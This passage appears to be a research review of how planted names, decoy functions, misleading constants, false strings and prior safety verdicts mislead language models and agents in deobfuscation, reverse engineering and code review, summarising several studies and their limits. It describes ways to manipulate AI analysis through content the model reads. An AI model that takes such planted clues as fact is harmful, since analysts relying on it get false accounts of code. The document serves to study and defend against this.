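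A program written from scratch helps explain the original only if it does the same thing. Guzmán Lorenzo checked the five new physics programs for four formulas and four numerical settings and found all of them in every program. The new pathfinding programs passed a similar check. These checks confirm that the main parts are present, but they don't establish that the old and new programs behave identically, which *CASCADE* describes as hard to prove for any deobfuscated program. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a benchmark for JavaScript deobfuscation, includes an example where a model's cleaned-up version of a short program prints three words in the wrong order. A model that writes a program from scratch has even more opportunities to make such mistakes.

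### Names that make no sense

`attraction` is wrong but believable, since it belongs in a physics simulation. Guzmán Lorenzo first thought that wrong names survived because they were plausible, so he tried implausible ones. He replaced `attraction` with `combustion` and `amplification` with `communication`, each the same length as the original name. In one version he changed only those two names, and in another he replaced all the settings' names with unrelated words. `combustion` survived in all five runs of each version. In the pathfinding program, he renamed the heuristic `invoice`, which also survived in all five runs.

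He had also tried replacing the vocabulary of the physics program with words from a single other field, and there the results varied widely:

| Vocabulary in the string table | Name for the repulsion setting | Runs that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | `attraction` | 8 of 8 |
| Unrelated words | `combustion` | 5 of 5 |
| Game development | `velocity` | 6 of 8 |
| Finance | `yield` | 3 of 5 |
| Engineering | `inductance` | 0 of 5 |

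With the engineering vocabulary, the model corrected every name. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model treats the names as a group, switching to the right vocabulary when the whole table seems to come from a different field but keeping the names when the table is a jumble. This would explain why the model kept an absurd name like `combustion` but replaced `inductance`, which at least belongs to physics.

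The game-development results don't fit this account very well. The model kept `velocity` as a name for repulsion in six of eight runs, but kept `acceleration`, from the same vocabulary, as a name for damping in none of eight. If the model judged only the table as a whole, it should have kept the two names about equally often. Individual words must matter as well, or the model must find some operations easier to recognise than others. The engineering vocabulary is also the only one the model corrected completely, and it differs from the jumble in its words as well as its coherence.

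In one exploratory run, the planted names sounded like malware, for example `exfil_range`, and the model ignored them and generated its own names from the algorithm. It may have done so because the planted names formed a coherent vocabulary from another field, or because they suggested malicious code.

### Giving the result to a second model

A natural precaution is to have another model review the deobfuscated code. In a small pilot, Guzmán Lorenzo gave fresh instances of Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 the deobfuscated program, with its wrong names and correct comments, and asked them to verify each name. Each model pointed out wrong names in two of its three runs, but neither ever produced code with all the names corrected.

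The reviewers noticed the problem more often than they fixed it, perhaps because the prompt asked them to verify names, not replace them. A programmer reading the review would still have learned something useful in four of the six runs. The pilot also weakens the contrast between readable and obfuscated code, because wrong names survived even though the code was readable and the right answer was in the comments. Three runs per model are too few to show how often that would happen.

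### Is keeping the name a mistake?

The model arguably did its job. The developer put `attraction` in the program before obfuscating it, so it is the original name. The stated aim of *CASCADE* is to recover original strings, because this saves Google's malware analysts a lot of manual work. Guzmán Lorenzo expects that Google's tool would return his planted names unchanged, although he hasn't tested this.

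Researchers usually treat the original names as the correct answers. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) obfuscated 51 Java projects and asked three language models to restore the names. Even in the best setting, the models recovered only 16.42% of the names exactly. One model proposed `getResource` for a method originally called `getURL`, a reasonable name that counted as a miss under exact matching. A model that corrected the mistaken name `attraction` to `repulsion` would also be marked wrong.

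People who work with recovered code can also have good reasons to want the original names. If a server sends the program a setting called `attraction`, renaming it on only one side stops the program from reading it. An analyst comparing two versions of a suspicious program may search for a distinctive name that appears in both. If the user only asks for deobfuscation, keeping `attraction` and adding the comment "Repulsion force strength" is arguably better than silently replacing the name, because the reader gets both the original name and an accurate description.

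That defence is weaker for the prompts that asked for checking. Someone who asks whether each name matches the maths needs to be told that `attraction` doesn't. The comment describes what the setting does but leaves the reader to notice that the name contradicts it. If the answers included nothing more, the model failed at the task, regardless of why it kept the name.

A better experiment would have the model give the name in the table and, separately, the name that best describes the operation. If a model keeps wrong names to stay faithful to the original, it should be able to give `repulsion` as the better name. The "rewrite with correct names" results suggest it can, since the right names appeared every time, but a word search can't show which name the model recommended.

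Ordinary deobfuscation tests don't fill this gap, because their obfuscators use meaningless names. In Queyrut and colleagues' study, a model first had to identify the names the obfuscator had changed. The best setup reached an F1 score of 91.56%. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged names that had been obfuscated. A method called `attraction` is a much less obvious candidate for renaming than one called `a`.

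### One author, one main model

Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the answers, and he didn't register his hypotheses in advance. One case in the study was the code of his own website, kieleth.com, which he protected with these methods. He discloses all this and has published his scoring script and the raw answers from the 192 automated runs, so others can check the counts.

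He also had Haiku 4.5 look for the two main wrong names in 20 answers, without giving it the script's results. Its results matched the script's on 17, and in the other three it found an `attraction` that the script had missed. The counts of surviving names are therefore probably accurate or slightly low. This check doesn't cover his judgements about the comments.

The website example adds little evidence. Claude Code spent more than three hours trying to reconstruct about 1,500 lines of code, using 137 tool calls, and the result didn't work and had wrong names throughout. But the protected code also contained decoy malware functions, altered constants and heavy obfuscation, so a single attempt can't show how much of the trouble came from the names.

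Repeating a test on the same program shows that the model behaves consistently, but shows little about how it handles other programs. Opus 4.6 kept both wrong names in all five runs even at temperature 0, but that setting removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so the runs are close to copies of one another. The study used two short programs built on well-known algorithms, and almost all the answers came from one model, so it provides little evidence of how often models keep wrong names in obfuscated code generally.

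Nobody appears to have published a replication on a newer model or on one from another company. The closest later evidence is Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, an exploratory account by a security firm that designs code protection. The firm's researchers gave compiled programs to Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.6 and in later sessions with Opus 5, and asked it to recover hidden strings. In one session, a filename contained "sh2", short for "string hider, version 2". The agent took it for a reference to a 1990s Hitachi processor and looked for a way to decode that processor's instructions.

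Quarkslab's researchers concluded that the agent trusted hints too readily, especially those that took some effort to reach, such as text behind a weak cipher. Names in an encoded string table also take some effort to reach. Guzmán Lorenzo similarly conjectures that decoded names may look reliable to the model just when obfuscation has made the algorithm hard to read. Neither tested the idea directly. A direct test could give a model the same flattened code with the same wrong names, once in a plain table and once in an encrypted one.

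## Decoys and false symbols in compiled programs

Filenames like the one that misled Quarkslab's agent are one of several kinds of clue that can survive in a compiled program. A symbol may name a function, a text string may describe a feature, and a well-known number may indicate a particular cipher. Someone who wants to protect a program can falsify any of these clues or add decoys, such as a function that looks like a password check but never runs.

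Such tricks are common in capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), where players recover a secret string called the flag. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at the firm Ricerca Security tested three AI agents (language models that run tools and act on the results) on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 competitions to learn which protections stop an agent, and why. They presented the study, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, at a workshop in February 2026.

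### Twenty-four puzzles, three attempts each

Each puzzle was a program that either printed the flag when given the right input or reported whether an input was the flag. The agents had the program but not its source code. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro through its website. Claude Code and Codex CLI had disassemblers, debuggers and the decompiler Ghidra. Their prompt told them not to guess the flag and to say so if they couldn't find it.

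Each agent attempted each of the 24 puzzles until it succeeded or had failed three times. Claude Code solved 15 (63%), Codex CLI 14 (58%) and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 19 (79%). Twenty-one puzzles were solved by at least one agent.

The researchers describe an agent's work as a loop in which it observes the program by running tools, comprehends it by forming hypotheses from the results, and plans what to do next. For example, it might disassemble a function, decide that the function decrypts the input, and write a script to reverse the decryption. Two people read the logs of the failed attempts and noted where in this loop each agent went wrong.

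### Over-trust and persistence

Nishizaka and colleagues use "over-trust in observations" to mean that an agent treats tool output, or its own intermediate hypothesis, as fact without validating it enough, and then plans badly. This is broader than deference, because an agent can over-trust its own guess.

"Plan persistence" means sticking to a wrong or inefficient plan after repeated setbacks. An agent that believes a false symbol but drops it after one failed test has over-trusted the symbol without persisting. Agents can also persist without believing anything false, for example by continuing to run a search that will never finish.

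The researchers also ran Claude Code and Codex CLI without a decompiler, making five setups in all. Their results table lists 41 failures across the five. Persistence appears in 26 of them, over-trust in 13, and both in 8. The other labels are "training bias", where an agent expects a program to follow familiar patterns, and "context limitation", where it loses track of earlier evidence during a long run.

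### A cipher with misleading constants

Over-trust appears in all four failures on a puzzle called GATTA, which encrypts the input before checking it. Analysts often recognise a cipher by the fixed numbers in its code. In the CTFtime write-up *T-reasure Chest (Reversing)*, a player calls the number 0x9E3779B9 a "big hint" that a program uses XTEA, a small cipher from the 1990s. The ciphers Salsa20 and ChaCha20 use the text "expand 32-byte k", which appears in disassembled code as large numbers like those in another player's write-up, *Flare on 11*.

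These numbers are useful clues but weak proof. XTEA's predecessor, TEA, uses 0x9E3779B9 too, so an analyst has to look at the operations to tell them apart. Both ciphers repeatedly mix the two halves of a block of data, `v0` and `v1`, with parts of a key, `k`:

```
TEA:   v0 += ((v1 << 4) + k[0]) ^ (v1 + sum) ^ ((v1 >> 5) + k[1])
XTEA:  v0 += (((v1 << 4) ^ (v1 >> 5)) + v1) ^ (sum + k[sum & 3])
```

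TEA always uses the same parts of the key in this step. XTEA uses a running total, `sum`, to choose one of four parts, so `k[sum & 3]` changes from round to round.

GATTA's code has the structure of XTEA, but its constants and key material suggest TEA or Salsa20/ChaCha20. In several runs the agent went wrong like this:

1. It observed the familiar constants.
2. It concluded that the program used TEA or ChaCha20.
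3. It planned its next tests around that cipher, which couldn't recover the flag.

After a failed test, an agent should re-examine the program's operations. Nishizaka and colleagues report that agents facing misdirection tended instead to explain away evidence that contradicted an early clue. The evaluators recorded over-trust when an agent named the wrong cipher, and persistence when it kept working with that cipher after repeated failures. They found both in three of the four setups that failed.

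ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved GATTA in 135 minutes, so the misleading constants didn't stop every agent. GATTA is also only partly an example of deference. The program's author planted the constants, but they don't explicitly identify a cipher, so the agent has to infer one from what it learned in training.

Agents made a similar mistake on 1Zwasm, a puzzle built on WebAssembly, an instruction format in which each instruction has a standard number. The puzzle came with a modified runtime that changed which number stood for which instruction. All five setups failed, and the researchers blame the agents' reliance on the standard meanings. Human players could find the change by reading the runtime's public source code.

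### A function that never runs

In the puzzle Jormungandr, the decompiler's output suggested that the program checked its input with a certain function. That function was a decoy and never ran. Several agents worked out an input that it would accept and arrived at a wrong solution. An agent could reason perfectly about the decoy's logic and still fail, because it wrongly believed that the program used the function.

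A write-up of a different puzzle, *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2026*, illustrates how a decompiler can show code that doesn't run. The program uses the length of the input to calculate where a function should start:

start = 0x401dd0 + ((length mod 32) XOR 14)

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For an input of 8 characters, 8 XOR 14 is 6, so the processor starts 6 bytes after the address 0x401dd0. That is in the middle of an instruction, and from there the same bytes form different instructions, including the real check. Ghidra starts from the function's nominal beginning, so it shows a tidy loop instead. That loop would run only if the input had 14 characters, 46, or another length that makes the XOR zero.

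A debugger can show whether a function runs, but Jormungandr also contained a check to hinder debugging, and its author had obfuscated its control flow and data. These protections may have mattered more than the decoy. In another puzzle, constructor, a decoy was the only protection, and all five setups solved it within 12 minutes.

Jormungandr is the paper's clearest example of misleading decompiler output, but it gives little support to the paper's count of over-trust. When Claude Code and Codex CLI had the decompiler, the evaluators attributed their failures to context limitation and persistence. They recorded over-trust only for Codex CLI without a decompiler. The evaluators may have recorded what stopped each run rather than the earlier mistake that led to it.

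### The same puzzles without a decompiler

If agents depended on the decompiler, they should do much worse without it. Nishizaka and colleagues repeated all 24 puzzles with Claude Code and Codex CLI after removing it, and checked the logs to make sure that neither agent had installed or used another. For 20 of the 24 puzzles, neither agent's outcome changed. On each of the other four, only one agent's outcome did:

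| Puzzle | Agent | With decompiler | Without decompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jormungandr | Claude Code | Failed | Solved in 11 minutes |
| ex-cute | Claude Code | Failed | Solved in 36 minutes |
| C0D3atr1x | Codex CLI | Failed | Solved in 15 minutes |
| What In Ternation | Codex CLI | Solved in 11 minutes | Failed |

Three gains and one loss could easily be luck. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on any one attempt would have a 66% chance of solving it within three attempts (1 − 0.7³). If the researchers gave it two sets of three attempts under identical conditions, only one set would succeed about 45% of the time.

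The comparison is good evidence that these agents rarely needed a decompiler. They used a disassembler on every puzzle, and on some they never opened the decompiler in any of their three attempts. They used the decompiler mainly to get an overview or find references to functions and strings, and usually worked out the important logic from the disassembly.

Removing the decompiler doesn't show whether the agents trusted it. Removal has no effect on an agent that never opens the decompiler, even if that agent would have believed its output. An agent that does use it loses accurate information along with any errors. The researchers also removed radare2, a tool that disassembles and debugs programs, so the test didn't isolate the decompiler's effect. The agents could still list the program's symbols and strings, which can also be false.

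A decompiler can also hinder analysis by leaving out details. The program ex-cute does its calculations through C++ exception handlers, and an analyst has to follow the processor's registers and stack to understand it, but the decompiler's C-like code hid them. Claude Code failed with the decompiled code available and succeeded when it worked from the assembly. The evaluators classified the failure as training bias, not over-trust.

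A researcher could measure how much an agent trusts the decompiler by adapting Liu and Gao's comparison of true and false notes. The agent would get accurate decompiled code in one set of runs and the same code with one false line in another.

### What caused the failures?

The study had no versions of its 24 puzzles without the misleading clues, so it can't establish how many failures those clues caused. It also can't give a rate of over-trust, because the evaluators analysed only puzzles that an agent had failed. This excludes cases where an agent believed a decoy but recovered, or spotted it at once. The two evaluators worked separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

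Many of the failures may come from a lack of understanding. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges by how far they got through eight stages. On hard challenges, the agents recovered the program's structure but stalled when they had to understand the program. More budget, persistence or reasoning effort rescued few of these runs. An agent may therefore keep a wrong cipher name because it can't work out the right one, rather than because it gives the constants too much weight.

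The puzzles are also small, and solving them is a narrower task than analysing real malware. The agents date from December 2025, and later models may be harder to mislead, although Benkraouda and colleagues found that newer, larger or more expensive models weren't reliably better at reverse engineering.

In a more recent example, from 2026, an agent resisted a suggestive name in a malware sample. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes how the company's malware-analysis agent, Ire, handled a function called `nf_unRegisterDriver`. The name suggests work on a network driver, deep inside the operating system, but the function writes to the Run key, a Windows setting that starts a program when the user logs in. Ire reported the name as suspicious but didn't claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Microsoft warns that a less careful agent might have done so.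 This is one success that Microsoft chose to publish about its own agent, so it is weak evidence of how often Ire resists such names.

### One false clue seen through three tools

Unlike the puzzle study, *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used matched programs. Santos-Grueiro compiled harmless programs in clean and misleading versions. Both versions passed the same behavioural tests, but the misleading one contained planted clues, such as a string suggesting that the program could steal passwords. He measured how much more often a model accepted the false claim suggested by the clues when they were present.

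The largest experiment used 30 programs and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without special safeguards, the difference was 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 9.6. The interval includes zero, so the planted clues may have had no effect on average. The estimate is also rough because Santos-Grueiro chose the exact claims to score after collecting the answers, and many answers didn't show clearly whether the model had accepted the claim.

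A later experiment gave much stronger results. Santos-Grueiro used 16 new programs and fixed the claims in advance. He gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 records from three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, and had each model draft a report that cited records for its claims. A simple rule then marked a claim as validated if the report cited enough suitable records for it.

With records from all three tools, the rule validated the false claim in all 32 drafts from the misleading versions, one for each program and model, and in 6 of 32 from the clean versions. The models proposed the claim and cited the records, but the rule determined whether the claim was validated. In all 32 drafts from the misleading versions, the models also repeated the false claim in the free text of the report.

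The three records came from the same source, although they looked like three separate pieces of evidence. In half the programs, all three tools had read the same location in the file. In the other half, they had read different locations whose contents the provenance records traced to a common origin. When Santos-Grueiro changed the rule to count records with a shared origin only once, the new rule validated none of the 32 false claims and still validated all 32 true claims in a control test.

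The original rule never accepted the false claim from drafts based on a single tool. That doesn't make one tool safer than three, because the rule also failed to accept many true claims from single-tool drafts. It accepted 9 of 16 true claims with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr, though it accepted all 16 with Ghidra. Combining the tools also made the clue more prominent and added tool names, so the experiment doesn't establish why the models cited more evidence when they saw all three.

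These results complicate the common precaution of comparing several tools. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a malware-analysis system in which agents work in sequence, each using a different tool, and must verify or reject the previous agent's claims. The company built it because reports based on one tool contained decompiler errors, unused code and invented capabilities. A second tool may well expose an error that only the first one makes. But if a misleading string is in the program itself, both tools can report it accurately, and their agreement adds no evidence that the string is true.

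## Names guessed by tools in decompiled code

An analyst can end up with false labels even if nobody planted any. When developers strip the names from a program before release, the analyst and her tools have to supply new ones, and some of these are wrong. A tool such as Ghidra or IDA stores these names in a working file, along with the decompiled code and the analyst's notes.

### Where the names come from

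After a few days of work, the names in such a file can have several origins:

- The original programmer chose them. Jiang, Jin and Lin (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, explain that stripping removes every name except those needed for dynamic linking, which connects a program to outside libraries when it runs.
- A tool recognised a library function by comparing its machine code with a collection of known functions.
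- The decompiler made them up by rule, such as the placeholder `v29`, or `n` for a variable that the program passes to a library function as a length.
- The analyst or a colleague guessed them.
- A model guessed them. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 23% used them to rename functions and 28% to rename variables.

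Names of different origins often look alike. In the line `memset(packet, 0, 0x400)`, which fills a block of memory with zeros, `memset` is a standard C function, so its name probably survived stripping or came from a library match. `packet` could be the analyst's guess or a model's, and the line looks the same in either case. Some tools show library functions in a different colour, but the colour disappears when the analyst copies the code into a prompt. A placeholder such as `sub_40197A` shows that nobody has named the function yet, but once somebody replaces it with a word, readers can no longer see that the original name was missing.

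### How accurate the guesses are

Researchers usually test automatic naming on programs whose source code they have. They compile a program, strip the names and compare a tool's guesses with the originals. A common score, token F1, splits both names into words and counts the words they share:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the guess
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the original name
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

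If the original is `parse_http_header` and the guess is `parse_header`, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

In *REFORGE*, Koller and Schmidt (2026) asked seven language models to name functions from 15 small C programs written for the test. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received Ghidra's decompiled code and some information about which functions call each other. Their average F1 scores ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29. On more than half of the functions, the first guess shared no word with the original name. Between 1.9% and 7.1% of first guesses matched it exactly.

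Exact matching is a harsh test. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites research in which two developers independently gave the same function the same name only 6.9% of the time. Koller and Schmidt therefore also compared the names' meanings, using a model that measures how similar two phrases are. About one in seven of the guesses with an F1 of zero were reasonable, such as "matrix multiplication" for `mat_multiply`. On average, the rest were hardly closer to the original than a random name.

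Token F1 can also be too high, because a guess can share most of its words with the original name and mean the opposite. For example, `is_sorted_ascending` scores 0.67 as a guess for `is_sorted_descending`. Won and colleagues use a score that accepts synonyms, but it has a similar weakness. In their worked example, `get_file_name` scores 0.8 as a guess for `extract_trim_name`. The score treats "get" as a synonym of "extract" and penalises the missing "trim", but it deducts nothing for the wrong word "file". With the usual definition of precision, the guess would score 0.67, but a reader who trusted it would still expect the function to deal with files.

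Naming tools are much more accurate on functions that were in their training data. Jiang and colleagues report that SymLM, an earlier tool, scored over 0.73 on its own test set but only 0.08 on functions that weren't in its training data. Programs also share a lot of code, and Jiang and colleagues identified 78% of their 2.2 million compiled functions as duplicates. A tool may therefore do well on common library code but badly on code specific to one program, which is often what the analyst wants to understand.

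Variable names may be even harder. Won and colleagues tested seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters on code for 64-bit PC processors. Five scored over 0.1 on code compiled without optimisation, and all seven scored around 0.05 on optimised code.

Koller and Schmidt call their figures illustrative, because their programs were few and artificial, and newer models may do better. But the seven models they tested mostly struggled with the same functions, which suggests that decompiled code often lacks enough information to recover a name. Without Ghidra's automatic names, a typical function contained only two meaningful words. Using such words to choose among a model's three suggestions worked slightly worse than taking its first choice.

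### Code that reads well but is wrong

Some models rewrite the whole function instead of only suggesting names. *DecompileBench* (2025) compared model-based decompilers with conventional ones and found that the models' code was easier to read but functionally less correct.

An analyst would normally check a name against the decompiled code, but the same model may have produced both, which makes a wrong name harder to catch. Suppose a function tests for descending order, but a model names it as a test for ascending order. If the model also writes `>` where the machine code has `<`, the name and the code agree but are both wrong. The analyst would have to go back to the assembly to find the mistake.

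### How one wrong name spreads

If a function contains too little information, a tool can look at the functions around it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, developed a method that does this. The first version, LmPa, asked ChatGPT for names and controlled what context it received. According to *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, users considered 75% of the recovered names good. The later version, GenNm, uses models that the researchers trained on decompiled code. It works in rounds:

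1. The model names the variables in each function, seeing only that function.
2. The tool adds these names to the prompts for the functions that call it and the functions it calls.
3. The model names the variables again with this context, and the tool picks a final name from the candidates.

In one example, the function `sub_401430` prepares a network packet and passes the variable `v29` to `sub_40197A`. From `sub_401430` alone, the model can't determine whether `v29` is an IP, TCP or UDP header. But it has already given the name `ip_hdr` to the matching input of `sub_40197A`, and when it is shown that name, it correctly uses it for `v29` too.

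On average, seeing names from neighbouring functions helps a model guess names in decompiled code. GenNm's precision was 5.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier tools, and Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to training the model to use those neighbouring names.

A wrong name can spread in the same way. GenNm names only variables, but the problem is easier to see with function names. Imagine a device that installs software updates using three functions, the first of which looks like this:

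```
int sub_1000(char *data, int n) {
    char total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += data[i];
    return total == data[n];
}
```

Suppose a decompiled function adds up the bytes of an update and compares the total with one final byte. This catches most accidental damage, but anyone who alters the update can also correct the total. If a model names the function `verify_signature`, the name wrongly implies that it checks cryptographic proof of who made the update.

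The second function, `sub_2000`, calls `sub_1000` and installs the update if the check succeeds. That call now appears as `verify_signature`, so the model names the second function `install_signed_update`. The third, `sub_3000`, downloads a file and passes it to `sub_2000`, so the model names it `secure_update`. An analyst checking whether the device accepts forged updates then finds three reassuring names. All three come from one guess, though they seem to support each other, much like the records from three tools in Santos-Grueiro's experiment.

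The second and third guesses may be reasonable given what is in the prompt. GenNm passes on names from neighbouring functions but not their code, because including the code would take more computation and long prompts make models less accurate. A model naming `sub_2000` under the same restriction couldn't determine that `sub_1000` only adds up bytes. Relying on the name guessed for `sub_1000` would be deference only if the prompt also included that function's code.

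GenNm's last step may not catch such a mistake either. It selects the candidate closest in meaning to the names of connected variables, such as `packet` over `buffer` for a variable linked to `ip_hdr`. If the connected name is wrong, this step can select a second wrong name that matches it. GenNm's average improvement doesn't measure how often that happens.

### How people used names from DIRTY

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested whether recovered names help people understand decompiled code. They used DIRTY, a 2022 model that predicts variable names and types. Their 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some reverse engineering experience.

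Each participant read four functions from open-source programs and answered two questions about each. The researchers randomly chose whether a participant saw a function as the Hex-Rays decompiler produced it or with DIRTY's names and types added. Participants preferred DIRTY's names, but the names made no statistically significant difference to their overall accuracy or speed.

On one question, DIRTY's version did much worse. The function `postorder` visits every node in a tree and calls another function on each one. Its three inputs are the tree, the function to call and some extra data, and DIRTY mixed up the last two. In simplified form, its version looked like this:

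```
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp) {
    ret = (e)(cmp, t);
}
```

The name and type of `cmp` suggest a comparison function, but the second line calls `e` and passes it `cmp` as data. Participants had to match each input to its purpose. Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Participants who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input, but those who got it wrong had relied on the names and types.

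Besides the misleading name, a change of type could also be a cause. In the plain version, the decompiler had correctly declared the second input as a function, but DIRTY replaced this with `void *`, a type that reveals almost nothing. Because DIRTY's version had both the misleading name and the less informative type, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Other results also suggest misplaced trust. Across the four functions, participants who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. In another function, DIRTY named a variable `ret`, which usually stands for "return value", though the function never returns it. On one question about that function, participants with DIRTY's version took about three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer. DIRTY's names seemed to help with a function that joins two file paths, so the overall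 difference may be small because some names helped and others hurt.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether names closer to the originals led to better answers. Most similarity scores predicted accuracy poorly, and on one, greater similarity went with slightly more wrong answers. But the study used only four functions, so this may just reflect which functions were harder to understand.

### How people worked with language models

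DIRTY's names were fixed in advance, but analysts can now ask a model for names and explanations as they work. Basque and colleagues studied this with 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant examined two programs of 26 functions and had to explain how to get at a secret stored in each. They used IDA and couldn't run the programs. For one program, chosen at random, they also had a plugin that could summarise functions, rename things, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. The plugin used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

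The researchers scored each explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the time taken. With a model, novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, about the same as the experts'. The experts didn't improve significantly.

The researchers also checked whether function names from models and people meant roughly the same as the originals:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms (13 functions) | 85% | 66% |
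| Other functions (37) | 57% | 65% |

The paper calls the difference on standard algorithms significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which wouldn't be significant, so one of the two must be a mistake. The difference on the other functions wasn't significant. The models' better results on standard algorithms fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that naming tools do best on familiar code. People also got about a third of the names wrong, so a name isn't reliable just because a person chose it.

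With a model, the average number of names, types and comments in participants' files rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who added more of these by hand tended to understand the program better, but those who had more added by a model did not.

Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps analysts because it makes them commit to an idea of what the function does. But people who already understand a function may also be more likely to name it. The study can't separate these explanations, because participants chose for themselves what to rename.

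Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) where none existed. In each case, a model had suggested it when asked to look for vulnerabilities. These participants spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved.

Models didn't make mistakes more common overall. Participants misunderstood something in 20 of the 96 explanations, half of them written with a model's help and half without. But only participants with a model reported things that didn't exist.

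### When a guess returns as a fact

In this study, the plugin sent the model the decompiled code of the function that the participant was looking at. In a working file, that code normally includes any names already saved, which creates a loop:

1. A model names a function.
2. The analyst saves the name.
3. Later, she asks a model about a caller of that function, and the prompt includes the saved name.
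4. The model uses the name to explain or name the caller, and she saves that result too.

The model can't tell its own earlier guess at a name from the original programmer's choice unless the file and the prompt show where the name came from.

Some analysts create this loop on purpose. One expert in the study renamed a few things and thought the model's suggestions improved afterwards. Another named the innermost functions first and then worked outwards to their callers. Participants who queried functions in that order spent less time on each, about 26 seconds compared with 47, although the effect was small. Basque and colleagues found no correlation between editing the code before asking a model and understanding the code. Working outwards may save time, but a naming mistake in an innermost function can then affect every name that follows.

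Researchers have measured some parts of this loop. Results from Koller and Schmidt and from Basque and colleagues show that models often guess wrong. The DIRTY study shows that people can believe a wrong name even when the code contradicts it. But its participants answered questions and didn't decide which names to keep, so the study doesn't show how often analysts save wrong names.

Evidence that models follow wrong names comes mainly from Shen and colleagues' experiments on readable code and Guzmán Lorenzo's on obfuscated JavaScript. In both, the researchers planted the wrong names. A model could be more likely to accept its own wrong names, because a name it once found plausible will probably seem plausible again. Guzmán Lorenzo's pilot, in which a fresh model reviewed deobfuscated code, comes closest to testing the full process of guessing names and then relying on them, but its wrong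 names were also planted.

None of these studies tests whether a model's own wrong guess misleads it later. A researcher could test this by collecting functions that a model has misnamed and asking the model, in a new session, to name their callers. Each prompt would include the code of both the caller and the misnamed function, and the misnamed function would appear under its wrong name, a placeholder or its correct name. If the wrong name produced more errors than the placeholder, the model would be deferring to its earlier guess, because the prompt contained the code needed to correct it.

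## Earlier safety verdicts in code review

A reviewer can use a function name to learn what the code is meant to do, but an earlier verdict also gives her a judgment of whether it is safe. Reviewers often have such a verdict because a scanner or a colleague has already checked the code, and a language model's prompt may include it too. Shahriar and colleagues tested how much these earlier verdicts change the model's own verdict.

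### A sentence in front of the code

The researchers gave eight models the same functions with different opening sentences. Some explicitly labeled the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. Others implied a verdict by stating only that the code had passed, or had not passed, the security checks that a project runs before accepting a change. A neutral prompt mentioned no earlier result.

The researchers made up these verdicts and gave the same one to every function in a test, whether or not the function had a security hole. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) applies a similar design to grading, with random earlier scores instead of verdicts.

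The C and C++ functions came from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The test used 435 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. A second collection, CleanVul, supplied 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions. These were all vulnerable, so the researchers could measure recall but not false alarms for those languages.

### How one word changed Claude's verdicts

These are the numbers of C and C++ functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged with each explicit verdict:

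| | SAFE | No verdict | VULNERABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged (of 435) | 266 | 318 | 388 |
| Repaired functions flagged (of 435) | 223 | 276 | 364 |

Claude's recall was 61.15% (266/435) with the word SAFE and 89.20% (388/435) with the word VULNERABLE, a recall gap of 28.05 points. On the repaired functions, its false-positive rate was 51.26% with SAFE and 83.68% with VULNERABLE, a false-positive-rate gap of 32.42 points.

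Changing the earlier verdict from SAFE to VULNERABLE made Claude flag 122 more vulnerable functions but also 141 more repaired ones, so more than half of the extra flags were wrong. Claude had become more willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Its flags were right 54% of the time with SAFE and 52% with VULNERABLE, when flagging at random would have been right 50% of the time. If the word had made Claude read the code more carefully, recall should have risen without a matching rise in false alarms.

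The trade-off would be much worse in an ordinary project, where far fewer than half of the functions are vulnerable. Suppose that 10 functions in 1,000 have a security hole and that Claude's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. With the label changed from SAFE to VULNERABLE, Claude would catch about three more of the 10 and raise about 320 more false alarms.

Shahriar and colleagues compare this behaviour to turning a volume knob. They plotted the gaps in recall and false positive rate for all 48 combinations of model, context type and wording, including the tests of author reputation and task wording. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994, so a 10-point rise in recall typically came with a rise of about 10 points in the false positive rate.

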